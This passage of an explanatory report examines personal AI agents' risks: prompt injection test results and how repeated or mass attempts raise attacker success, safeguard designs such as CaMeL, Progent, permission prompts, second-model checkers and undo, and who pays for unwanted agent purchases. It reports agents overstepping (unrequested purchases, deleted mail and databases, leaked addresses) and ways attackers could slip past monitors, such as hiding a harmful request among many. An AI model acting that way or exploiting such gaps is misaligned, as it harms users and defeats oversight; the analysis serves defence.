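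Anthropic considers this a stress test, since a real attacker couldn't practice on the exact task. When one of Anthropic's filters detects a request that might involve hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All of the successful attacks came from that model's replies, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A user who chose an agent because Fable 5.1 is robust would still have been exposed whenever the filter passed a request to Opus 4.8.

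Browser tests are closer to what a personal agent does, and their results are more encouraging. Anthropic tested its agent Claude Cowork in 110 browser environments, with ten attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which also block tool calls that look dangerous, none succeeded. However, Anthropic developed these attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so someone targeting the current system might find better ones.

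### Why a rate per attempt understates the risk

Someone who wants to break into a particular mailbox can send more than one email. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

GPT-6 Astra's attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts corresponds to a *p* of about 0.6%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success over 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. An attacker could send 500 emails at almost no cost, which would raise the chance to about 95%.

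In practice, attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are harder to attack than others. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, 25 would almost always have included a success, but the measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. So the formula probably overstates what an attacker could do to Astra, but an attacker who rarely succeeds in one attempt can still be likely to succeed over many.

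Attackers also kept finding attacks that worked throughout the competition. Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the last thousand attempts worked about as often as the first thousand.

Real attackers face obstacles that the tests leave out. They usually can't see how the agent responded, so they learn little from a failure. They don't know which tools it has, and repeated attempts may attract attention. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need some practice before succeeding. OpenAI and Meta run their agents on their own computers, so they are well placed to notice someone practicing on their customers.

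An attacker who doesn't need a particular victim can try many people once instead of trying one person repeatedly. If an email misdirected 0.1% of the agents that read it, sending it to a million of them would produce about 1,000 victims. But millions of agents may run on the same model, and a text that fools one may well fool most of the others, so the number could also be far higher or close to zero. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. Prompt injection can therefore affect many households at once, while most of the errors described so far usually affect one at a time.

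### The case that it will never be eliminated

David C argues that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be, because a language model doesn't itself enforce a distinction between instructions and data, even when developers mark outside text as data or train the model to prioritize instructions. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that an unprivileged user tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks a language model is "inherently confusable". If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

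OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks later, mainly by comparing prompt injection to fraud. It wrote that both are "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", because attackers will keep adapting. But it was optimistic about reducing the risk. It uses an automated attacker that has access to the target model's reasoning, which outsiders don't, and can test an attack in simulation before using it. OpenAI hopes to find most attacks this way before criminals do, and to train each new model against them.

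OpenAI doesn't appear to have changed its position. In the prompt injection section of its September 2026 system card, it calls GPT-6 Astra its most robust model so far but doesn't claim to have solved the problem. Better scores wouldn't refute the argument made by the NCSC's David C. He could accept that a model resists 99.79% of attacks and still say that nothing guarantees it will resist the next one.

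The scores do weaken the practical side of his case. People use many systems that occasionally fail, such as spam filters that miss some fraud. If attacks became rare and difficult enough, most users might reasonably accept the risk of letting an agent manage their calendar, though perhaps not their savings account.

### Designs that limit what a stranger's text can do

Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes be wrong about whose instructions to follow, and to build the harness so that these mistakes can't do much damage. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from the chip company NVIDIA, reviews several such designs. David C also recommends this approach, and he and its supporters all expect models to be fooled sometimes, so they disagree less than it might seem. The open question is how much useful work an agent can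 do under limits strict enough to keep the damage small.

One of the strictest designs is CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan before it reads anything from outside. For the errand of moving a dentist appointment, a design like this could work as follows:

1. A model sees only the user's request. It writes a plan to find the clinic's email, note the appointment time, check next week's calendar and send the clinic a proposal.
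2. The harness also has a policy, which is a set of rules about what the agent may do. For this errand, the policy allows one email, and only to the clinic's address in the user's contacts.
3. The harness carries out the plan. The clinic's email can supply the appointment time, but it can't add a step.
4. Before each action, ordinary software checks it against the policy and blocks anything the policy doesn't allow.

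If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the agent doesn't carry it out, because no step in the plan forwards mail. This protection works even if the model fails to recognize the attack, and repeated attempts don't weaken it, provided that the software has no bugs and the policy is right.

The guarantee covers which steps the agent takes, but not whether the information it uses in them is true. A false email could still give the wrong appointment time, and the agent would then try to move an appointment that doesn't exist. Policies can limit some of this. One example policy for CaMeL lets the agent create a calendar event only if the user trusts everyone invited.

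An agent with a fixed plan can't adapt when something unexpected happens. Suppose the receptionist replies that the clinic now takes changes only through an online form. The user would want the agent to follow this instruction even though it comes from an outsider, but the agent can't, because its plan has no step for filling in a form. Xiang and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents need to be able to change both their plans and their policies, since otherwise even a harmless error can stop the work.

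Once outside text can change the plan, though, an attacker can try to use that text to change it too. Xiang and colleagues find weaknesses in several more flexible designs. Progent uses a language model to update the policy during the task, but that model reads unrestricted outside text, so an attacker can target that model instead. PFI replaces outside text with placeholders before the model that chooses the actions sees it. This reduces the attacker's influence, but the model may not work well with placeholders, and some tasks need the text they hide.

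Xiang and colleagues propose a compromise in which a model may approve changes to the plan but receives only a short, structured description of each change, never the email that prompted it. In the dentist example, it might receive "add step: fill in appointment form on clinic's website" and judge whether that fits the user's request. An attacker would have much less room to influence this decision than if the model read the whole email. But the design no longer offers a firm guarantee, because it still relies on a model's judgment.

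Published tests probably make the strict designs look more useful than they are. In AgentDojo, which Xiang and colleagues call the most popular benchmark for these attacks, only six of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy, so an agent that could never do so would fail only those six for that reason. The share is probably much higher among everyday errands, which depend on other people's replies. Xiang and colleagues also say that existing benchmarks use fixed attacks, which makes defenses that rely on a model's judgment look safer than they are.

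David C highlights a simpler rule from a social media discussion. While a model is processing text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. A stranger can't send mail from the user's account, so an agent reading a stranger's email couldn't either. This rule would have prevented the resignation letter. But the clinic isn't allowed to edit the user's calendar, so an agent following the rule strictly couldn't read the receptionist's reply and then move the appointment. The Record, a security news site, reports that one proposal David C mentions would, by its author's own admission, "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

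Strict designs therefore suit jobs whose steps are known in advance, such as a morning news digest or a weekly summary of bills. They are much less suited to the open-ended errands that companies advertise.

Some attacks would get past even a perfect separation of instructions and data. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the plumber, and the inbox contains a convincing fake invoice with a thief's bank details. The invoice doesn't need to contain any instructions, because the user has already asked the agent to pay. A policy that allows transfers only to verified contacts would stop the payment, but it would also block the first payment to any real plumber until the user had confirmed the account.

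## How well do confirmation prompts, access limits and undo prevent harm?

Access limits and undo prevent harm more dependably than confirmation prompts because they work even when the user isn't paying attention. In a large test by Anthropic, people who had to approve each command stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. No safeguard reliably catches an action that looks just like what the user asked for, and each one makes the agent less convenient.

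### Who decides when to ask

A confirmation prompt can come from the model or from the harness. The model may classify its next step as sensitive and output a question for the user instead of a tool call. Or the harness may hold every "send email" call until the user clicks a button, whatever the model writes.

Only the harness's rule still works when the model is wrong. If a model takes "find cheap eggs" to mean "buy cheap eggs", the purchase looks like part of the job, so the mistake that causes it also removes the confirmation prompt that would have caught it. Summer Yue's order to wait for her approval had this weakness because it existed only as text in the model's context. A rule in the harness against deleting mail without a click would have survived compaction.

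Companies rarely publish how often their agents ask before consequential actions. In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user overstepped less, but some models consulted the user far more often than others. Even an agent that often asks may not ask every time. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative web pages, found that OpenAI's Operator sought confirmation in sensitive situations and avoided the manipulation better than the other agents tested. However, Operator also bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler without asking him.

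Meta uses both kinds of prompt. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta designed its newer Muse Wonder models to check with users before important actions. Meta still recommends human confirmation before anything irreversible. In Muse itself, a separate system called Sentinel can hold an action and prompt the user, even if the model hasn't done so.

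A prompt from the harness can still fail if it shows the wrong information. For example, the agent might write the prompt's text and describe an email as "Reply to Viktor about the invoice" after putting Sergei's address in the tool call. If the user approves it, the email goes to Sergei. The harness can avoid this by showing the address, amount or delivery date from the call.

Approval can also cover more than the user realizes. OpenClaw's documentation warns that its approvals reduce the risk of accidents but don't make files read-only. An approved command can change any file that the computer's permissions allow it to change.

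### How people answer the prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of these requests are for harmless commands that a careful user would approve too, so the high approval rates don't prove that people are careless. It would be better to test whether people reject the harmful requests.

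Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command didn't run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

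The testers had none of their own files at risk, so people protecting their own mail or money would probably do better. A prompt like "Pay Instacart $31.43?" is also easier to judge than a line of code. Anthropic was about to replace most of these prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to publish figures that made the prompts look bad. But low stakes don't easily explain why testers got worse during a session, since the stakes didn't change.

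People also switch prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts disabled. Prompts about harmless actions take time to answer, and a user who gets tired of them may also remove the protection against harmful ones.

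The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, and then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. That person has little to do most of the time, gets less practice at the work, and has to step in when something unusual happens. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) draws on this line of research to argue for tools that identify the consequential choices an agent made without telling the user, and the evidence needed to check them.

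Confirmation prompts become harder to review carefully as an agent improves. Suppose an agent asks for approval ten times a day and one request in 400 is wrong. The user sees a bad request every 40 days. If the agent improves until one request in 4,000 is wrong, the user sees a bad one about every 13 months. The user is much safer overall, but after more than a year of approving good requests, they are more likely to approve the bad one out of habit.

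*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource. In its model, sending more actions to a person for review can make the system less safe, because a tired reviewer approves actions that a fresh one would have stopped. An attacker could exploit this by triggering many requests and hiding a harmful one among them. A harness should therefore limit how often it prompts the user. Meta seems to agree, since its executives told Axios that asking about every small action leads people to approve by reflex. Muse lets lower-risk tasks go ahead if the user has already authorized them.

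### Approving a plan first

People pay more attention to plans than to single steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Part of the difference must come from taste, because a user can reject a safe plan for being clumsy. Still, the high rejection rate for plans shows that many people read them and expect to change them.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. They had 48 participants supervise agents that operated a computer on the live web, using four oversight strategies. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved. They measured how often the agent took a problematic action and how often the participant corrected one once it was visible.

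The choice of strategy affected how often agents took problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether people corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but participants didn't improve as much at stepping in when something went wrong. Having a control to use wasn't enough, because intervening depended partly on recognizing that a moment needed their judgment. No strategy was best on every measure of participants' opinions.

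The study had 48 participants and four strategies, so it can detect only fairly large differences. It also doesn't show why plans helped. The participants may have removed bad steps, or the agent may have worked better from a written plan. Either way, plans would be useful in a product, because one plan takes less time to read than 30 prompts.

Experienced users already work this way. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use software agents. The developers set limits in advance and planned jobs with the agent, as well as watching it work and reviewing the results.

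A plan can't include what the agent hasn't found out yet. The user will approve a sensible step like "Delete old newsletters" without knowing that the agent counts the school's weekly bulletin as a newsletter. Listing the senders would make the plan more useful, but the agent would have to read the inbox first.

### Narrow access and spending caps

An agent can't send an email if its connector only allows reading, even if the model has misunderstood the request, lost an instruction or followed instructions in a stranger's message. Narrow access therefore prevents more kinds of error than any other safeguard here. But it doesn't prevent mistakes in the tasks the agent is still allowed to do, so an agent with read-only access to mail can still overlook an urgent message.

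Access limits reduce what the agent can do, and the user has to decide in advance by how much. Some products now offer finer choices than the account providers do. Axios reports that Muse's permissions can apply to a single task, service, transaction or period of time. A limit that expires would help with the dentist errand, where the agent would otherwise keep its access after the user's authorization ended.

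A separate account is a cruder way to get a similar result. A user could give the agent its own email address and forward only travel bookings to it. The agent then couldn't leak a medical letter, because it would never have received one. But the user has to remember to forward each booking, and a hotel may not accept a change from an address it doesn't recognize.

A per-order spending cap limits the size of each bad purchase but not the number of them. A $100 cap would have allowed Fowler's $31.43 egg purchase, and it would allow a $90 order every day unless the user also set a monthly cap. Caps also apply only to payments. The agent that committed Sebastian Heyneman to a sponsorship did it by text message, so a cap on his card wouldn't have stopped it from making the promise.

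### Rules outside the model

A harness can add rules of its own that are finer than the account provider's scopes. *Progent* (2025) describes a system that checks each tool call against a list of rules before carrying it out. A developer or user could write rules like these for a grocery agent:

- Allow an order if the total is under $120 and the delivery address is the user's home.
- Forbid any change to the saved payment card.
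- When a rule blocks an order, ask the user instead of trying again.

Ordinary software applies the rules, so the model can't override them. The rules can also cover details such as an address or an amount, which the user would have to check in a confirmation prompt.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) finds several weaknesses in the approach. The guarantee is only as good as the rules, and people make mistakes when they write them by hand. The rules also apply only to tool calls, so they don't prevent an agent from telling the user something false. Progent can have a language model write or update the rules, which saves work but again relies on a model's interpretation of what the user wants.

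A list of forbidden actions can't block an action it doesn't match, according to lecture slides from UT Austin. A rule against deleting mail, for example, wouldn't stop an agent from moving it to a folder the user never opens. A list of allowed actions is safer because it blocks anything nobody thought of, but that includes harmless steps, and each blocked step interrupts the task.

### A second model that checks actions

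A second model can also check each action in place of the user. Sentinel does this in Meta's Muse. It runs on the same cloud computer as the agent but separately from it, and Meta says nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user. Muse can't override it, according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026).

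That design makes Sentinel hard to bypass, but doesn't show how often it recognizes a mistake. Sentinel was already running when Muse gave Matt Robb's address to a stranger. A message to a buyer may have looked like part of the sale. Sheasha, a vice president at Meta, which sells Muse, writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes" but expects these systems to make them less frequent and less damaging.

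Anthropic has published error rates for its own version, the "auto mode" in Claude Code. It works as follows:

1. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check.
2. For other actions, a checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision, or the results of earlier calls, which might contain a stranger's instructions.
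3. It first gives a quick yes or no, and leans toward blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the model reasons through the case and decides again.
5. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring back the user.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. An agent that takes 100 harmless actions a day would be wrongly blocked every two or three days, which most people could tolerate. But the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

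In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a piece of work as consent to overwrite the work's history. Anthropic tried changing the instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits. A second model has the same problem as the first because neither can see limits that the user didn't write down.

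Even so, auto mode caught obvious dangers much more often than people did. In the study with 1,053 testers, it blocked 937 of the planted commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers caught only six that auto mode had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

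At the end of October 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps. The published data cover only Claude Code, where "outside the project folder" is a fairly clear boundary. Nobody has defined a similar boundary for a person's friendships or finances, so auto mode's check may miss more when an agent is writing to relatives.

Checking also takes computing time. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five models as supervisors of other agents in 87 runs. The two that prevented the most damage, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, wrote about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens at each checkpoint, compared with about 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Most supervisors rarely interfered with runs that were going well, but GPT-6 Luna raised false alarms in 8 of 25 such runs.

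### Delay, undo and a stop button that works

A delay gives the user time to notice a mistake before it takes effect. Gmail can hold an outgoing email for up to 30 seconds, which is enough for someone who spots a typo just after pressing "send" but nearly useless when an agent sends the email while its user is asleep. A harness could hold messages to new contacts for an hour and notify the user, but this would slow the agent down when speed matters, such as when booking the last table at a restaurant.

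Undo is the most forgiving safeguard because it works after a mistake, even if the user didn't foresee it. But it depends on who controls the result. In a mailbox, the harness can move emails to the trash instead of deleting them, and record each move so that it can reverse 200 of them at once. An order is easy to cancel until the store packs it. A message can't be taken back after someone has read it.

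The user must also notice a mistake in time. Muse shows people a full record of what it has done and plans to do, which makes noticing possible but not certain. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing code written by agents. They ran tests and looked at the output but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A personal agent's mistakes are often easier to see than a software bug, but a missing email isn't, because the inbox doesn't show what used to be there.

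A stop button works only if the harness handles it. If a user types "stop" in the chat, the model has to read the message and follow it, and it may not see the message until it has finished a series of calls. The harness can end the loop at once and refuse further calls, whether the user presses stop on a phone or on the computer that runs the agent. Yue needed a stop button like this. It is almost no trouble for the user, but it can leave a job half done, with one flight canceled and the replacement not yet booked.

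Stopping an agent also takes time and attention. According to a primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, people can intervene meaningfully only if they know enough, see enough and have enough control to act before a small error grows. The coding agent that deleted a database in nine seconds was too fast for a stop button to help, but a delay before large deletions might have given someone time to intervene.

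### Tidying an inbox and reordering groceries

Suppose one user tells an agent, "Tidy up my inbox." The inbox holds 1,000 emails, mostly newsletters, but also a charity's yearly statement that the user needs for a tax return. Another user says, "Reorder the usual groceries." The agent might order four cartons of eggs instead of one, or replace out-of-stock cookies with a similar brand that contains nuts, which a child in the family is allergic to. The table shows which errors could get past each safeguard if it were used alone.

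| Safeguard | Tidying the inbox | Reordering groceries |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt before each deletion or order | The user stops reading after 100 prompts and approves deleting the statement. | The user sees "cookies" on the list and approves the order. |
| Narrow access | An agent that can move mail, but not send or delete it, buries the statement in a folder. | The extra eggs cost too little to exceed a $120 cap. |
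| Rules outside the model | A rule allows deleting mail from the charity's newsletter address, which also sent the statement. | A rule limits each item to double the usual amount, which stops the eggs but not the cookies. |
| A second model | It takes "tidy up" as consent to delete the statement. | It sees a grocery order that the user asked for. |
| Undo | The user looks for the statement after the trash has been emptied. | The store doesn't take back opened food. |
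| A stop button | The agent finishes before the user looks. | The agent places the whole order in one step. |

The two errands need different safeguards. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that a product should specify what kind of oversight deletions, payments and messages each need, though it need not be the same for all three. Tidying an inbox involves hundreds of small actions that are easy to reverse. If each prompt took three seconds, approving 1,000 deletions would take 50 minutes, and the user might as well do the job by hand. A better design would remove the agent's ability to send mail or delete it permanently, show the user one list of senders to approve, and keep everything recoverable.

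A weekly grocery order is a single action that becomes hard to reverse once the food arrives. One prompt a week is unlikely to wear anyone out if it shows what has changed since the last order, such as "eggs: 4 cartons, usually 1" and "cookies: new brand". A spending cap and a quantity rule would limit the harm in weeks when the user clicks without reading.

With these combinations, the eggs would almost certainly not arrive. The cookies still might, if the user notices the new brand but doesn't check the ingredients. The harness could block them only if the allergy were recorded. The tax statement would be safe in an archive but not in a trash folder that empties after 30 days, so it is safer for the agent to archive emails and never delete them.

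## Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing?

In the United States, the user usually pays for an agent's unwanted purchase unless the shop takes it back or the card issuer reverses the charge. Card fraud protections help little, because the user gave the agent access to the account. The law is much less clear about whether the company behind the agent owes the user anything.

### One shirt and four parties

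*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a dispute over a shirt. A user asks an agent to find one for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. When the user challenges the charge, the shop's records show an order from the user's account, the agent company's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment records show a charge. These records can all be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the instruction.

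Suppose the shirt cost $28 and the user paid by card. If the payment was unauthorized, the card issuer generally refunds the user first, according to *The Next AI Frontier*, an analysis by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The issuer can then take the money back from the shop through a chargeback, unless the shop can show that the user authorized the payment. After a chargeback, the shop has lost the $28 and perhaps the shirt. If the payment was authorized, the user bears the cost.

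The agent company made the mistake, but it isn't the seller, so it pays only if someone has a claim against it. Large shops can negotiate contracts that require agent companies to cover these losses, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), another law firm's analysis. Small shops are less likely to have the bargaining power to do this.

The agent in this example plainly overstepped, but a purchase the user forbade isn't necessarily "unauthorized" in the legal sense.

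### What "unauthorized" means in US law

Regulation E covers debit cards and bank transfers. It limits a user's loss from unauthorized transfers to $50 if they report the problem within two business days and $500 if they report it within 60 days, according to Bankrate.

*§ 1005.2 Definitions*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's copy of the rule, defines a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the user started it without actual authority and the user got no benefit from it. But this excludes transfers by anyone to whom the user gave the card, password or other means of access, until the user tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. Under an official comment, the user is "fully liable" if, for example, a relative or co-worker with that access goes beyond what the user allowed.

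On this reading, a user whose agent bought the shirt with a debit card pays the whole $28, even if they told the agent not to buy it, because they stay liable until they notify the bank.

For credit cards, the bureau's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, part of Regulation Z, caps a user's liability for unauthorized use at $50. The user owes nothing if someone without authority orders online with only the card's details. But use counts as unauthorized only if the person had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority exists when the account holder's own conduct gives others good reason to believe that someone may act for them. The instruction not to buy took away the agent's actual authority, but the shop saw a valid login and a saved card. Whether these create apparent authority depends on state law. An official comment again makes the user liable for a relative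 or co-worker who exceeds the authority they were given.

Goodwin considers the question of whether the user or the bank pays "largely settled". The outcome probably is, but the legal reasoning is less settled because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, and an AI agent is neither. A court could treat the agent as the user's tool, or treat the company that runs it as the person who received access, and the user would probably pay in either case. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that, as of October 2025, courts had yet to apply the traditional law of agency to autonomous AI systems.

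Prompt injection is harder to classify. Both regulations protect a user when a thief obtains the card through fraud. The comment on credit cards also covers a thief who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, but the comment on debit cards doesn't include that wording. So if a planted message makes an agent buy a gift card for a stranger, a user who paid by credit card seems to have a stronger argument than one who paid by debit card.

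Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* gives the common advice to set up a separate checking account with a small balance for the agent. This limits the total loss, but it also puts the payments under Regulation E, which gives the user weaker rights to dispute them.

### Disputing the goods

A user who can't dispute the payment may still be able to dispute the goods, because Regulation Z lets cardholders challenge a charge for something they didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin warns that people who only dislike what their agent chose have a reason to make one of these claims, and that the shop bears the loss in practice. Shops with too many chargebacks can face penalties or lose their payment processor.

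When cardholders have a claim against the shop, they can usually also raise it against the card issuer and withhold payment in the meantime. They must first try to settle the matter with the shop. The purchase must also have cost more than $50 and taken place in their home state or within 100 miles of their address, with exceptions for cases such as a shop that issues its own card. The shirt and Geoffrey Fowler's $31.43 eggs were too cheap to qualify. Even for a more expensive order, the user needs a valid claim against the shop, and a shop that delivered exactly what the agent ordered has usually done nothing wrong.

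Some protection is voluntary. In November 2026, Kiplinger reported that American Express was the only credit card provider to cover incorrect purchases by AI.

### Contracts that no human read

Users might also argue that they never agreed to buy anything. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, makes that argument difficult. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer.

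The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used to start or respond to an action without a person's review. That definition fits Muse and Dots well, although the drafters' examples are an online bookstore and a carmaker's ordering system. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it. Section 9 attributes what the program does to the person using it. The drafters' comments explain that a tool's user is generally responsible for its results, because a tool "has no independent volition of its own". The drafters also foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

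Section 10 lets people cancel some mistaken transactions. For example, someone who orders 1,000 widgets instead of 100 from an automated shop can cancel if the shop's system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must notify the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them.

This doesn't help when the user's own agent makes the mistake. The comments limit the right to human errors and leave most machine errors to the contract and the general law of mistake. Under that law, a buyer is more likely to be able to undo a contract if the seller had reason to know about the mistake. A grocery store has little reason to question an order for 72 eggs, but it might have to question one for 7,200.

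None of these rules settles what the agent company owes the user. Goodwin expects courts to decide case by case, looking at what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Its example is an agent that books a connecting flight within all the user's stated limits but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that the ticket had to be usable, even though they never said so. A court would then have to work out what the user would have wanted, which is much the same problem the agent faced.

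### What Target's terms say

A shop can answer some of these questions in its terms. Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026), updated on March 22, allow only AI agents that both the user and Target have approved. An approved agent may sign in, fill a cart, place orders and start returns, subject to any limits the user sets. Target treats anything the agent does within those permissions as the user's own action. Users must review what the agent does and promptly report anything outside the permissions. Target accepts no responsibility for a third-party agent's conduct and doesn't guarantee that the agent will act "exactly as you intend".

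If the shirt came from Target, the company's terms say a dispute would depend on the permissions in effect at the time, evidence of what the user authorized, account protections and the law. An agent with permission to place orders would have acted within that permission, even though the user had told it not to buy. The chat might be evidence that the user didn't authorize the purchase, but the terms also count purchases by an authorized agent as authorized, without mentioning limits.

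The terms also require individual arbitration for most disputes and rule out class actions. Few people would go to arbitration over a $28 shirt, so returning it is probably the best solution, though returns work less well for groceries that have already been delivered.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

UK regulators have been clearer about shops' agents than about users' agents. According to Downes's *I'm a consumer rights expert*, written for the consumer group Which?, the Competition and Markets Authority said in March 2026 that retailers are responsible when an AI agent they use breaks consumer law, even if another company designed it. Fines can reach 10% of a retailer's worldwide turnover. This responsibility would cover a shop's agent that misstates a price, but not a customer's own agent that orders the wrong shirt.

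Downes says it is not yet clear whether two other protections, chargeback and Section 75, apply to a purchase made after an AI recommendation or inside an AI platform. Section 75 gives UK credit card customers extra protection for items costing between £100 and £30,000. UK payment rules also require "active consent" at the point of sale, which Downes gives as the main reason fully autonomous agents weren't readily available in the UK. The rule works like a compulsory confirmation prompt, so it should prevent some unwanted orders but may also make approved orders harder to dispute.

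In the EU, the 2015 payment services directive treats a payment as authorized only if the payer consented to it. The directive doesn't address whether a broad instruction to an AI agent counts as consent to each purchase the agent makes. This question is more pressing now that Dots are available in the UK and the European Economic Area.

Who pays may not matter much for many purchases, because online shoppers in the UK and the EU can usually cancel within 14 days of receiving goods, without giving a reason. They may have to pay the return postage. The right doesn't cover fresh food or a hotel room for particular dates.

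### Signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to provide better evidence of what the user approved. It uses mandates, which are digital documents with a cryptographic signature that exposes later changes. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the Checkout Mandate records what the user is buying and the Payment Mandate records the payment for it. When the user is present, a purchase works roughly as follows, according to the payments company Eco and the documentation for UCP, a shopping protocol that can use AP2:

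1. The shop prepares a checkout with the items and terms, and signs it.
2. The user approves the purchase, which produces the two signed mandates.
3. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the company that provides the user's payment details, which verifies it and returns a credential for the payment.
4. The agent gives the shop this credential and the Checkout Mandate. The shop checks that the checkout matches the one it created and starts the payment.
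5. Receipts for the checkout and the payment complete the record, and either side can use them in a dispute.

If the user won't be present, they sign "open" mandates in advance. These set constraints, such as which shops and items are acceptable, and the agent chooses a purchase that meets them.

A mandate for a finished checkout is good evidence that the user approved four cartons of eggs, though they may not have read the quantity. But an open mandate shows only that the user approved the limits and that the order fell within them.

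A shop that required mandates would refuse the shirt order if the user had never signed one allowing it. But the user might have signed an open mandate a month earlier for clothes under $30. The later instruction not to buy would be in a chat with the agent company, where the shop couldn't see it. The order would pass every check because it fits the mandate, and the record would become evidence against the user. The flight with the one-hour connection would also pass, because nobody set a limit on connection times.

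Luitel points out that AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an earlier version had a purely illustrative table of who might be liable, which separated wrong choices the user had approved from those they hadn't.

Luitel proposes that the agent company turn each request into limits for that task, such as "no purchase", and that the user approve them before the agent starts. The shop would then check those limits at checkout. This would have stopped the shirt order, but users would have one more thing to approve for every errand.

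The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents like these to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority. According to Luitel, the bill wouldn't expressly require records that connect the agent company, the shop and the payment service.

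Visa's Trusted Agent Framework gives agents credentials that banks can verify, and Mastercard's Agent Tokens link a particular agent to a user's account and instructions. Both help shops and banks tell approved agents from unknown bots, but an approved agent can still misunderstand its user. Mastercard gives the example of an agent that takes "pants" in the British sense and orders underwear. According to Goodwin, Visa's rules also require companies that offer agent payments to enforce limits that match what the user delegated. Following these rules probably protects a company from Visa's fines, but not from its customers' claims.

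### Banks shut agents out

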